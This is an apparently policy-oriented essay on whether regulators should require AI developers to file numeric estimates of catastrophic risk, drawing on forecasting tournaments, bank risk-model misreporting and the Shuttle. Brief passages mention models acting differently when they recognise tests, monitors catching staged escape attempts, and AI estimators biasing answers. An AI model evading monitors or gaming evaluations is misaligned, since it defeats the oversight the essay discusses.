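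How strongly the objection applies depends on the cause of the catastrophe. Analysts know roughly how often conventional attacks happened without AI, so for those planned with a chatbot's help, the main uncertainty is how much the chatbot adds to the risk, which trials can partly measure. Analysts have much less evidence for estimating the risk of large biological attacks. They have almost none for loss of control, so the objection applies almost fully there.

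A regulator would learn more from separate estimates of these risks than from their total, which can hide differences in how reliable the estimates are. Suppose a developer puts the yearly risk from conventional attacks at 0.1%, correct to within a factor of 3, and the yearly risk from loss of control also at 0.1%, correct to within a factor of 100. The total is 0.2%, but the true figure could be above 10%, and almost all of that uncertainty comes from the loss-of-control estimate.

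Narayanan and Kapoor do accept forecasts of milestones, such as benchmark scores or economic effects, because forecasters can build a track record on them. The EU's Code of Practice requires forecasts of this kind, of when a model will reach the next capability tier. The definition of the milestone still matters. When they wrote, the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 96% probability of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure but thought it meant little, because the question defined parity by performance in graduate exams.

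### How far forecasters disagree

Without precedents or theory, an estimate of catastrophic risk depends on judgement, and judgements about AI vary widely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, with Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who considers it effectively zero.

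People who study the question for months don't agree either. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate short-term forecasts. Participants discussed their reasons in teams and could earn money for persuading others. The table gives their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, as Narayanan and Kapoor report them.

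| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

Participants in the tournament also forecast the risk of catastrophes, defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. In a summary Hadshar wrote with the institute, the superforecasters' median probability of an AI catastrophe is 2.13% by 2100 but 0.01% by 2030. Spread evenly, the first figure is about 0.03% a year and the second about 0.001%. The superforecasters evidently expected most of the danger to come later, so dividing a figure for the century is a poor way to derive a filing for next year.

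*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussions. In a follow-up by the Forecasting Research Institute, 22 people who disagreed about AI looked for forecasting questions that could change their minds by 2030. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, more than 160 times the sceptical group's 0.12%.

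Some of this disagreement would not affect a developer's filing. When the organisers asked superforecasters to assume that very powerful AI would arrive by 2070, their extinction estimates more than quadrupled, so part of the dispute was about how capable AI would become. A developer estimating next year's risk from a model it has already tested doesn't have to forecast that, but it still has to judge how attackers would use the model and whether safeguards would hold.

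The choice of forecasters affects the results too. Tokson says that in one survey a majority of AI experts put the risk of extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more, well above the 3% median in the tournament. About 42% of the tournament's experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about AI is common. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such selection inflates the estimates. But *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned. Learning about the subject may make people worry more, or worried people may be more likely to study it.

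The wording of a question can affect an estimate more than the evidence does. In a related survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the organisers asked for odds instead of percentages and gave different examples. A member of the institute's staff, replying to a comment on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, thought the effect was probably smaller among experts and superforecasters, who are more used to such questions, but nobody had tested this. A regulator's form should therefore require a single notation and avoid suggesting an answer.

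Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate overall on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known outcomes when the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*. Both groups underestimated AI progress and overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Participants who were more accurate on the short-term questions did not tend to give higher or lower estimates of long-term risk.

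The median of the participants' answers was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, so a regulator could gain something by asking for several independent estimates. But a median can't remove an error that most of the forecasters share. *Who could re-estimate the figures, and how would adversarial review work?* considers whether a structured review would narrow the disagreement.

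### Checking a small probability against events

A regulator might hope to find out from experience whose estimates are right. Suppose one expert thinks that a developer's models carry a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe and another thinks the risk is 0.1%, and that at the start the regulator considers both equally likely to be right. The chance of a year without a catastrophe is 0.99 on the first view and 0.999 on the second, so each quiet year favours the second view very slightly. To reach odds of 20 to 1, the regulator needs n quiet years, where

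(0.999 / 0.99)ⁿ = 20

This gives n ≈ 331. The table shows how the wait grows as the risks get smaller.

| Higher estimate (per year) | Lower estimate (per year) | Quiet years needed for odds of 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 31 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 331 |
| 0.2% | 0.02% | 1,662 |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 3,327 |

Ten years without a catastrophe would favour an annual risk estimate of 0.1% over one of 1% by only about 1.1 to 1. Five developers with the same independent risk would provide five years of evidence every year, cutting the time needed to reach 20 to 1 from 331 years to 66. But this calculation assumes a constant risk, and developers replace their models every few months. A single catastrophe, which the estimates are supposed to help prevent, would be far more informative because it would multiply the odds in favour of the higher estimate by 10.

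Narayanan and Kapoor also illustrate how many forecasts it can take to detect errors about rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives an estimate below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, each forecaster would have to make about 100 million forecasts before the better one had a 95% chance of a higher score under the logarithmic rule, which penalises confident errors heavily. Under the Brier score, which uses squared errors, each would need about a trillion. The numbers are this large because the forecasters differ only on events with a true probability below 1%, which are one in a hundred, and each such event affects the score very little.

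Those huge numbers come from mixing rare events with common ones. A regulator could instead ask a forecaster about 331 independent, rare events that could happen within the next year. If the forecaster gave each a 1% chance and none happened, that result would be 20 times as likely if the true probabilities were all 0.1% than if they were all 1%. A regulator could therefore detect a forecaster who habitually overestimates small risks. It's harder to know whether a forecaster with a good record on, say, dam failures and cable breaks would also estimate AI risks well.

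Counting near misses could also shorten the wait. Suppose about 100 serious near misses occur for every catastrophe. The higher estimate then predicts one near miss a year and the lower estimate one every ten years, so just over three years without any would give the same odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the lower estimate. This would work only if the regulator knew the approximate ratio and developers reported near misses reliably. Jackson and colleagues note that records of events that might serve as precursors are poor.

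### What modellers can still validate

In other fields, analysts test risk models against past outcomes, as when insurers compare flood models with flood records. The 22 experts at Jackson and colleagues' workshop could not do this for catastrophes that haven't happened. They suggested partial checks but did not resolve the difficulty.

One way to test an estimate is a sensitivity analysis, in which analysts vary each input to see how much the result changes. In Anterola and colleagues' estimate for cybercrime, for example, the assumed baseline affects the total far more than the simulated network attack does, so a reviewer with limited time should examine the baseline first. Jackson and colleagues warn that some models' conclusions change across the plausible range of inputs, and that adding detail can make this instability worse when the data are poor. A stable result can still be wrong,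 since all versions of a model may omit the same danger.

Researchers can also test individual parts of a risk model. If a developer assumes that AI raises a novice's chance of completing one step of a cyberattack from 10% to 15%, it can run a randomised trial in which only one group of novices uses the AI. Detecting that difference reliably would require roughly 700 people in each group, which is expensive but far quicker than checking the estimate against actual catastrophes. Someone could keep a list of such assumptions, with the evidence for each, and revise the estimate when one proves wrong.

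A third check is to build several models with different structures. Suppose three teams estimate the yearly damage from the same AI system at $2 billion, $10 billion and $50 billion, but all find that vetting customers would prevent more damage than adding another filter. The regulator could not rely on any of the totals, but it would have good reason to ask for vetting. Climate scientists and epidemiologists combine models in a similar way. The models need to be independent, because teams that copied the same incident data might agree only because they shared that data.

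The incomplete scenarios discussed earlier also matter more for some uses of the estimate than for others. If a model covers only a third of the risk, a reported 0.2% means the full risk is 0.6%. The model might still identify the best safeguard among those it covers, but a developer would wrongly pass a limit of 0.5%. Jackson and colleagues therefore think lower bounds may be enough for setting priorities, whereas enforcing a limit may require cautious assumptions and upper bounds.

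Using AI to replace scarce experts, as Murray and colleagues did, raises a separate concern because the system giving the estimate may have the same design as the system being assessed. More capable systems might also recognise the purpose of the exercise and give biased answers, and this bias would be hard to detect without real outcomes to compare them with.

### Events nobody has imagined

Testing cannot correct a model for a scenario that its builders never thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) divides catastrophes into those that people have observed, those they have imagined but not yet seen, and those nobody has imagined. It warns of the "Lucretius problem", the tendency to assume that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen.

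As a remedy, Carpenter and colleagues propose that an agency write a detailed story of an AI catastrophe and pay experienced underwriters to estimate its probability and cost. In one of their examples, a terrorist uses AI to design a nerve agent and spreads it on the New York subway. The agency would add the results to the estimate for observed events, publish both, and repeat the process with a new story. US insurers already do something similar. A federal terrorism insurance programme asked them to estimate their losses from a car bomb on a particular corner in Atlanta, and gave details of the amount of explosive, the radioactive material and the wind.

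Their mathematical model compares this process with an analyst who relies on observed events and notices an imagined danger only with probability π. If λ is the danger's yearly frequency and ξ its average harm, the analyst's estimate is too low by

(1 − π) × λ × ξ

A danger that occurs once in 1,000 years and kills 1,000 people on average has an expected harm of 1 death a year. An analyst with a 30% chance of noticing it would, on average, leave out 0.7 deaths a year. This omission lowers the estimate of how often catastrophes occur, but doesn't necessarily affect the estimate of how bad each one would be.

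The result depends heavily on the assumption that the underwriters' errors average out to zero. People who have just read a vivid story may overestimate its probability, and Carpenter and colleagues discuss what happens if estimates inflated by fear lead a regulator to block a technology. They recommend keeping the writers and underwriters independent of each other. The stories' detail creates another difficulty, because a bomb at one corner at 11 a.m. on one Tuesday is almost impossible. The underwriters therefore have to estimate the risk from the whole class of similar attacks, and the agency has to make sure that the classes don't overlap.

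If a standard form required an allowance for missing scenarios, a developer could use the method to estimate it. If the last ten stories had increased the total by half, the developer would have good reason to expect further stories to add more. If they had added 2%, the list might be nearly complete, or the writers might have run out of ideas. Carpenter and colleagues concede that the estimate leaves out the third group of catastrophes, and that people who have speculated a lot may become overconfident that little remains.

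### Would a duty without numbers do better?

Given these weaknesses, a regulator could ask for a safety case instead of a probability, as Belfield suggests for large training runs, or rely on capability thresholds. A reviewer can find a gap in a safety case without agreeing on any probability, and a second laboratory can repeat a capability test within weeks. But neither approach removes the uncertainty about harm. Jackson and colleagues point out that safety cases are also hard to verify and are not meant to cover every danger. Capability tests, as the first section explained, are only an input to a risk estimate.

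Supporters of numeric estimates argue that these alternatives contain probabilities that nobody has written down. This is largely true of safety cases. Suppose a developer makes three independent claims: its model can't plan an escape, its monitors would catch an attempt, and its staff could shut the model down in time. A reviewer is 95% confident in each. If the case needs all three to be true, the reviewer should be only about 86% confident in the conclusion. If any one of them would be enough to prevent a disaster, the chance that all three are false is about 1 in 8,000. The same written claims could support either calculation, so the reviewer needs to know whether the case depends on all three or only one, and whether a single mistake could undermine them all.

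The argument is weaker for capability thresholds. Suppose a release would bring $1 billion in benefits and might cause a $100 billion disaster. On a simple comparison of expected costs and benefits, releasing the model makes sense only if the chance of disaster is below 1%. The company's decision to release therefore implies only a probability below 1%, and the company may never have considered whether it is 0.9% or 0.0001%. It may also have set the threshold without comparing costs and benefits. A duty to file a number would then make the company produce a new estimate, possibly with very little evidence, rather than disclose one it already had.

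Whether such estimates are worthwhile depends partly on how people would read them. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. They would reserve that label for estimates about a thousand times lower, and they take this as evidence that numbers communicate poorly. But without the figure, her listeners would have heard only that she was optimistic, and nobody would have noticed that she meant something different by the word than Narayanan and Kapoor do.

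For loss of control, a regulator could ask for a safety case with numbers only where the developer can test them. For example, the developer could stage escape attempts and count how many its monitors miss. If the monitors caught all of 300 independent attempts, the developer could be 95% confident that they would miss fewer than 1% of attempts of that kind. The developer would still have to argue in words that a real attempt would resemble the staged ones. A model that could recognise tests might deliberately act differently in a real attempt.

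## Would developers understate their own figures?

Even a developer that reports its honest best estimate may be wrong by a factor of ten or more. It may also have a reason to prefer the low end of the range, because a high figure could delay a release or put off customers. A company that cared only about money would understate its risk whenever

G > p × F

where G is the gain from filing the lower figure, p is the chance that a regulator detects the understatement and proves it, and F is the penalty.

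Suppose a law bars the release of any model with a yearly catastrophic risk above 0.2%, a developer's best estimate is 0.5%, and adding enough safeguards to meet the limit would delay the release and cost the developer $500 million. California's maximum penalty for a misleading statement about catastrophic risk is $1 million per violation, according to a California Legislature analysis of SB 53. If one such fine were the only penalty, understating the estimate would save the developer $499 million even if it were certain to be caught. A court would have to count 500 separate violations to cancel the gain.

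According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the bill set the maximum penalty at $10 million. That is still only a fiftieth of the gain. A 2024 bill, which the governor vetoed, allowed penalties in the hundreds of millions of dollars, according to a Reuters report in The Sun (Malaysia). But if the chance of detection and proof is 10%, even a $300 million penalty costs the company only $30 million on average. The penalty would have to exceed $5 billion to outweigh the gain.

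SB 53 itself sets no limit on risk, so a high figure would not block a release in California today. If a law required only a number, a developer's main gain from understating it would be keeping business that a high number might drive away. The temptation to understate is therefore greatest when the number decides whether a model may go ahead.

### Costs beyond the fine

A company that understates its risk also faces additional damages in court (L) and lost business (R) if the truth comes out, so a fuller version of the condition is

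G > p × (F + L + R)

where p is now the chance of exposure by anyone. If exposure would cost the company $5 billion in damages and lost sales, understating a risk to save $500 million would pay only if the chance of exposure were below about 10%. L includes only the damages that the false figure adds, since victims could sue after a catastrophe anyway. It also can't exceed what the company is able to pay. At $10 million a life, a pandemic that killed a million people would do $10 trillion of harm, far more than any developer could cover, so the threat of damages deters least where the harm is greatest.

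Staff are more likely than a catastrophe to expose the false figure. If the true risk is 0.5% a year, there is a 99.5% chance that nothing happens in the first year. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* says that whistleblowers may go to the state's attorney general or a federal authority if they reasonably believe that the developer has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger. Companies must also maintain anonymous channels for reporting concerns, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. But lawmakers removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, the Assembly analysis notes, and contractors may include outside testers.

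If 20 employees know the real estimate and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting the understatement, the chance that at least one reports it is about 33%. If only three know, the chance is about 6%. A dishonest company would therefore keep its real estimate within a small group, leaving fewer people to find mistakes in it.

Competition can increase the gain from understating. If one developer files an honest figure and has to delay its model, its rivals can win the customers it would have served, so they have more to lose by reporting a high figure. Jean-Edouard Colliard, writing at the European Central Bank, found a similar effect in a model of banking. When a minimum capital rule forces some banks to lend less, interest rates rise, which gives other banks more reason to adopt optimistic risk models. Anterola and colleagues worry about a related race to the bottom in AI safety,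 in which a company with strict thresholds faces pressure to match a competitor whose thresholds are weaker or harder to check.

### How a low figure can arise without a lie

The inequality describes deliberate understatement, but a company can also reach a low figure through a series of choices, each of which its analysts could defend. The table starts from a hypothetical estimate of 1% a year.

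| Choice | Multiplies the estimate by | Estimate after the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out hard-to-model scenarios that make up 30% of the risk | 0.7 | 0.70% |
| Set three uncertain inputs 20% below the best guess | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 | 0.36% |
| Assume that an untested filter stops 80% of attackers instead of 60% | 0.5 | 0.18% |
| Consult a panel of experts whose median estimate is 30% lower | 0.7 | 0.13% |

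The final figure is about an eighth of the first, although nobody has made a false statement. The assumption about the filter halves the share of attackers who get through, from 40% to 20%. The choice of experts could easily matter more than it does in the table. In the forecasting tournament described in the previous section, the AI experts' median estimate of extinction risk was about eight times the superforecasters', and a company could make a reasonable case for consulting either group.

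A company can also revise its estimate until it meets the limit. Suppose repeated estimates of one model's risk vary around 0.4%, with 90% of them within a factor of 3 of that figure. A single estimate then has about a 15% chance of falling below a limit of 0.2%. If the company redoes the analysis until it passes, and the results are independent, it has a 56% chance of passing within five attempts. Each revision might correct a real mistake, but analysts who look for mistakes only when the figure is above the limit will leave in errors that make it too low.

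Banks have similar freedom when they calculate their possible trading losses. They choose a simulation method, how long to assume they will hold their investments, and how many years of past prices to use. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova found that these choices produce systematic differences in reported risk, and that banks with little equity (shareholders' money that absorbs losses) tend to choose less conservative methods.

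### What banks reported

The best evidence on whether companies understate risk comes from bank lending. Under the Basel II rules, which took effect in Germany in 2007, banks could use their own models to estimate the chance that each borrower would default within a year. A lower estimate let the bank hold less capital against the loan. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) examines 1,603 German banks, 45 of which chose this option. Supervisors approved the models one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years the 45 banks' estimates affected the capital requirements for only some of their loans.

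Behn and colleagues could therefore compare estimates for the same firm in the same year. The estimates were 22–29% lower for loans whose capital requirements depended on them. If regulators had used actual default rates instead of the banks' estimates, the required capital for loans under the new approach would have been €34.7 billion, or 76%, higher. Interest rates were also higher on these loans than on loans still awaiting approval for the new approach, which suggests the banks knew the loans under it were risky.

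Banks understated their figures most where they had most to gain, such as when they were short of capital. They also did so more where the rules let them estimate more of the inputs themselves, and less for the few borrowers with outside credit ratings, which supervisors could use as a check. Behn and colleagues think the banks exploited the discretion that the rules gave them, but don't accuse them of outright fraud. Estimates for existing loans did not change significantly when those loans moved to the new approach. The problem was worse for loans that banks made after the reform.

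*Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) compared 15 banks' default estimates on 14,870 loans, each made jointly by several banks, so differences between borrowers could not explain the results. Banks with less capital reported lower risk. Across a loan portfolio, estimates of default probability could differ by up to one percentage point, enough to raise a typical portfolio's capital ratio by as much as a third.

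The pattern remained after Plosser and Santos allowed for lasting differences between banks, and it was strongest for private borrowers, about which outsiders know least. Both findings count against the innocent explanation that banks with little capital are simply less cautious. The low-capital banks' estimates also explained less of the variation in the interest rates they charged, so these banks seem to have priced loans using information they left out of their reports to the regulator. Plosser and Santos point out that departments within a bank have the same incentive, because they compete for its capital. An AI company's product team could similarly press for a low estimate if its launch depended on one, even if the chief executive wanted an honest figure.

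Trading losses give a more direct test, because a bank reports its risk in advance and outsiders can later compare that figure with the bank's losses. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) used 497 quarterly observations from 16 large banks between 2002 and 2013. Each bank reported a daily loss that it expected to exceed on only 1 trading day in 100, or about 0.63 days a quarter. On average, losses exceeded the reported level on 0.54 days a quarter, close to what honest reporting would produce. But when a bank's equity fell by one standard deviation, its losses exceeded the reported level on 1.17 more days in the following quarter.

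Begley and colleagues also used the penalty rules to separate incentives from poor modelling. A bank whose losses exceeded its reported level five or more times in a year faced closer scrutiny and a higher capital requirement. Banks that had just crossed that line already faced much of the penalty, so they had less to lose from further breaches. They had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as banks just below the line. Modelling skill is unlikely to change sharply between four breaches and five, so the difference is probably due to incentives.

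These penalties were apparently too weak, even though regulators could observe the losses. In *Banks' Next Top Model*, Sizova (2022) studied revisions to banks' risk models and concluded that the penalties did not deter misreporting and gave banks little incentive to improve the models.

### The Space Shuttle estimates

NASA's managers and engineers disagreed about the risk of the Space Shuttle far more than the banks disagreed about their borrowers. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Rogers Commission's report on the 1986 Challenger disaster, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. Working engineers gave the high figures, and managers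 gave the low ones.

Estimates for the main engines also varied by source. Managers again put the chance of failure at 1 in 100,000. Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer, put it at 1 in 10,000, and NASA's own engineers at the Marshall centre put it at 1 in 300. An independent engineer who consulted for NASA thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable.

Feynman gave two possible explanations for the managers' figures. They may have wanted to protect NASA's funding by assuring the government that the agency would succeed, or they may have sincerely believed the figures because they communicated so poorly with their engineers. A penalty for false statements could deter deliberate understatement but would do little about sincere mistakes.

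He also described how standards slipped without anyone openly abandoning them. NASA's original rule was to certify an engine for a given running time only if two sample engines had run for twice as long without failure. After turbine blades cracked at the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA set the limit for those blades at 1,375 seconds, which removed the safety margin. It then argued that only a complete fracture counted as a failure, and by that definition no engine had failed. An AI developer could similarly start counting a safeguard as broken only when a tester obtains complete instructions for a weapon, when its rule had originally counted any useful step.

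The engineers were too optimistic as well. A later NASA analysis, described in a news report reposted on the space history site collectSPACE, put the risk at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, ending with Challenger's. On those figures, the shuttle had about a 7% chance of surviving the 24 flights before the disaster. Those successful flights probably reassured people, since Feynman found that officials often treated earlier flights as evidence that a known fault was acceptable. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) found that the risk did not fall much over the first 25 flights because NASA had not addressed its main causes.

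### How far these cases apply to AI

An AI developer would resemble the banks in that it would know more about its product than the regulator, choose many of the assumptions, and be worse off if its estimate were high. Researchers could detect the banks' bias because borrowers default and trades lose money often enough to compare with the estimates. They could not do this for AI catastrophes, so a developer's bias would probably be harder to detect. The developer also has far more room to choose between plausible values. A bias of the size Behn and colleagues found would turn a risk of about 0.27% into 0.2%, which would hardly matter for the invented filing because its range is far wider.

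The Shuttle is a closer match because it was a new technology with a short record, and its managers were under pressure to keep to a schedule. It also shows that estimates inside one organisation can differ by a factor of a thousand. But it is a single case, and NASA's engineers had records of rocket failures and tests of individual parts. AI developers have fewer such records, although they can count how often attackers get round their safeguards. NASA also had no regulator to compare its figure with a limit.

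The bank studies give good reason to expect some understatement when a high figure would hurt the developer reporting it. They can't show how large the understatement would be in AI, and they are not evidence that any particular developer has understated its risk.

### Reasons to report a high figure

A developer might also gain from exaggerating its risk estimates. Calling its technology dangerous implies that the technology is powerful, which may attract investors and talented staff. Alarm can also increase support for rules that weigh more heavily on smaller rivals. An annual compliance cost of $20 million is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, but 10% for one that takes in $200 million. In the Reuters report, Collin McCune of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz objected that start-ups lacked the resources to handle the requirements that a patchwork of state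 laws would create. Anthropic's support for SB 53, listed in the Assembly analysis, is weak evidence that it wanted to burden smaller rivals, because the law's heaviest duties apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

These motives affect statements about AI in general more than they affect filed estimates. A chief executive's alarming forecast about future AI may help the business, but filing a high estimate of the risk from its current products could stop the company from selling them.

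But fear of blame could lead a developer to file a higher figure. After a disaster, an analyst who had estimated 1% would look better than one who had estimated 0.01%, and neither would attract much attention if nothing happened. Anthropic raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low", but doing so did not risk breaching a legal limit. The banks' record also suggests that companies can be cautious when they have little to lose by it. From 2002 to 2006, trading losses exceeded the reported level on only 0.09 days a quarter, compared with an expected 0.63, and Begley and colleagues read this as a sign of conservative reporting. A developer well below its limit might similarly add a generous margin, then reduce it as its models' estimated risk approached the limit.

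### Estimates as evidence in court

A high figure could protect the analyst and still expose the company to a lawsuit. Suppose a developer files an estimate of 0.5% a year, releases its model, and an attack kills 60 people. At $10 million a life, the harm is $600 million, so the expected harm was $3 million a year. If the company had rejected a safeguard that cost $1 million a year and would have cut that in half, the victims' lawyers could use the company's own figure to argue that it was negligent under Learned Hand's test. Without the filing, they would need an expert to estimate the probability, and the company could dispute that estimate.

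Company lawyers might therefore tell staff to write as little as possible, or to send their analysis through the legal department to try to keep it out of court. Engineers might stop recording their doubts, and managers could be as badly informed as NASA's were. This objection is serious because a regulator would learn less from a carefully worded filing than from a frank internal memo. But writing less would give a company only limited protection, since its emails and test results can already become evidence, and it may look careless after a disaster if it avoided estimating its risk. An implausibly low estimate could also hurt the company in court as much as a high one.

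A safe harbour, meaning legal protection for companies that meet set conditions, would make developers less likely to understate their figures. SB 53's good-faith exemption covers only the law's own ban on misleading statements. A stronger version would stop victims from using a filed estimate as evidence. US law already prevents parties in civil damages suits from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence. However, this protection would most benefit a company that estimated a 5% risk and released its model anyway. Lawmakers could protect the estimate but let victims rely on evidence about the company's tests, safeguards and decision to release.

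Confidential filing is another option. California's SB 53, as archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lets large developers confidentially submit summaries of the risk from internal use of their models. It exempts these reports from public records requests and requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to restrict access to only those staff who need the information. The exemption doesn't mention lawsuits, so a court could probably still order a developer to hand over its own copy.

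Keeping the filings confidential would reduce both the gain from understating and the chance of exposure. Suppose a developer would gain $500 million by understating its risk, including $300 million from customers who would leave if they saw the honest figure, and would lose $4 billion if exposed. If the filing is public, understating pays when the chance of exposure is below 12.5%. If it is confidential, those customers never see the figure, so the gain falls to $200 million and understating pays only when the chance is below 5%. But outside scientists and journalists can't question the figure either, so the chance of exposure could fall below 5% unless the regulator has its own way to check.

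## What could make honest reporting pay?

A regulator that can't check an estimate could set payments so that a developer does best by filing the probability it really believes. The standard tool is a proper scoring rule, a penalty formula under which an honest forecast costs the least on average. The quadratic version charges

penalty = K × (q − x)²

where q is the filed probability, x is 1 if a catastrophe happens that year and 0 if not, and K sets the stakes. If the developer believes the probability is p, it expects to pay K × [p(1 − p) + (q − p)²]. Its filing affects only the second part, which is zero when q equals p.

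The table shows the penalties when K is $1 billion and the developer believes the risk is 1%.

| | Files 1% | Files 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty after a quiet year | $100,000 | $1,000 |
| Penalty after a catastrophe | $980.1 million | $998.0 million |
| Average penalty, given a 1% risk | $9,900,000 | $9,981,000 |

Understating the risk tenfold costs the developer only $81,000 on average, because the penalty depends on the square of the small difference between the filed and honest estimates. In the previous section's example, a developer saved $500 million by filing 0.2% instead of 0.5%. K would have to exceed $55 trillion to cancel that saving.

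The logarithmic rule penalizes low estimates more heavily. It charges K times the negative logarithm of the probability the developer gave to the actual outcome. With K at $1 billion, the tenfold understatement costs about $14 million on average. But K would still have to be about $315 billion to cancel the $500 million gain, and then even an honest developer would owe about $1.7 trillion after a catastrophe.

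No developer could pay that, and victims' claims might bankrupt it anyway. If the regulator can collect only after years without a catastrophe, the quadratic penalty is K × q², which is lowest when the developer files zero, so the rule rewards the wrong answer. A $1 billion deposit, paid in advance, would solve this problem for the quadratic rule. But if capital costs the developer 8% a year, the deposit would cost it $80 million a year to create an incentive worth $81,000.

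Scoring rules also assume that the forecaster gains nothing else from its answer. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma (2026)* analyses a conflict that arises for AI agents when their supervisor both scores their reports against outcomes and uses the reports to decide what to approve. A developer would face a similar conflict if its filing could block a release.

### Scoring events that do happen

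Scoring works better on frequent events. Suppose a developer believes attackers get past its filters in 10% of attempts but reports 1%. Independent testers stage 1,000 attempts, and the regulator applies the quadratic rule to each with K at $1 million, so the total stakes are again $1 billion. Understating the rate now costs the developer about $8.1 million on average, a hundred times as much as before. The developer also pays within weeks, while it is still solvent.

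This gives the regulator an honest figure for one input to the risk model. The developer could still choose a low value for the number of attackers or the chance that a successful attacker goes on to kill people.

Near misses are closer to the catastrophe, but the developer usually controls the count. If it is penalized for having more near misses than it forecast, it has a reason not to look for them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy (2025)* discusses the immunity provisions of the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which protects pilots from penalties if they promptly report their own unintentional violations. It also raises the possibility of reporting fatigue. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop suggested similar protection for AI developers that disclose a danger before they have a safeguard against it. A regulator could score developers' forecasts of outsiders'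 test results and give immunity for near misses that developers report themselves.

A regulator could also make a licence's value depend on test results instead of asking for a forecast. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) studies licences of this kind. For example, a developer might pay $10 million for a licence that is worth $100 million if its model passes all 50 randomly chosen tests and nothing if it fails any. A model that fails 1% of such tests has a 61% chance of passing all 50, so the licence is worth $61 million on average. A model that fails 10% has only a 0.5% chance, so the licence is worth about $0.5 million on average. A developer that knows its model fails more than about 4.5% of the time would lose money on average by applying.

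Singh and colleagues prove that such a scheme can attract every compliant provider and keep out every non-compliant one only if, roughly, any random mixture of two non-compliant models also counts as non-compliant. Checklists often fail this condition. Suppose a model must refuse at least 75% of dangerous biology requests and at least 75% of dangerous cyber requests. One model refuses 100% and 60%, and another refuses 60% and 100%. Both fail, but a developer that randomly sends half its traffic to each refuses 80% of both kinds and passes. An attacker could then resend a request until the model that is weaker on that topic answered it. The regulator could close this loophole by rejecting all such mixtures, but it would then also reject a single model that refused 80% of both kinds.

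Singh and colleagues tested their licences on problems such as fairness, not on catastrophic risk. To use the licences for catastrophic risk, the regulator would also need tests that resemble real attacks. Even then, it would learn only whether a developer expected to pass those tests.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

Reciprocal scoring replaces the missing outcome with other people's forecasts. The organiser divides forecasters with good records into two separate groups and pays each person according to how closely they predict the other group's median. If everyone expects the other group to research the question carefully, the best way to predict its median is to do the same.

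In a 2021 preprint, *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested the method on questions whose answers could be checked. They asked 1,284 people recruited online to forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, such as temperatures, oil prices and COVID-19 cases. One group could win prizes for accuracy under the Brier score, a second for matching a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), and a third in a random draw. Error was measured relative to the third group, and lower scores were better. The median score was −0.53 with Brier scoring, −0.52 with reciprocal scoring and −0.34 with the random draw. The difference between the first two could easily be due to chance. When the comparison included the whole range that each person gave, Brier scoring did slightly better.

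In a second study, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters estimated how many American lives various pandemic policies would save. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. But their combined median forecast of US deaths from COVID-19 in 2020 was 280,000, and the true figure was just under 379,000. Agreement between independent teams doesn't prove either is right. Seven of the 19 participants who completed a survey afterwards admitted they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief.

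None of this tested probabilities as small as 0.2% a year. A more basic problem is that a developer may know things about its own systems that outsiders don't. If a forecaster knows something that the other group doesn't, the best prediction of that group's median ignores it. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams, so that someone in the other group will probably find the same fact. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding it, the chance that all miss it is only 0.5%. Large teams don't help when an alarming test result never leaves the company. Reciprocal scoring could motivate an outside panel to work carefully, but it would reward a developer for predicting what less informed people think.

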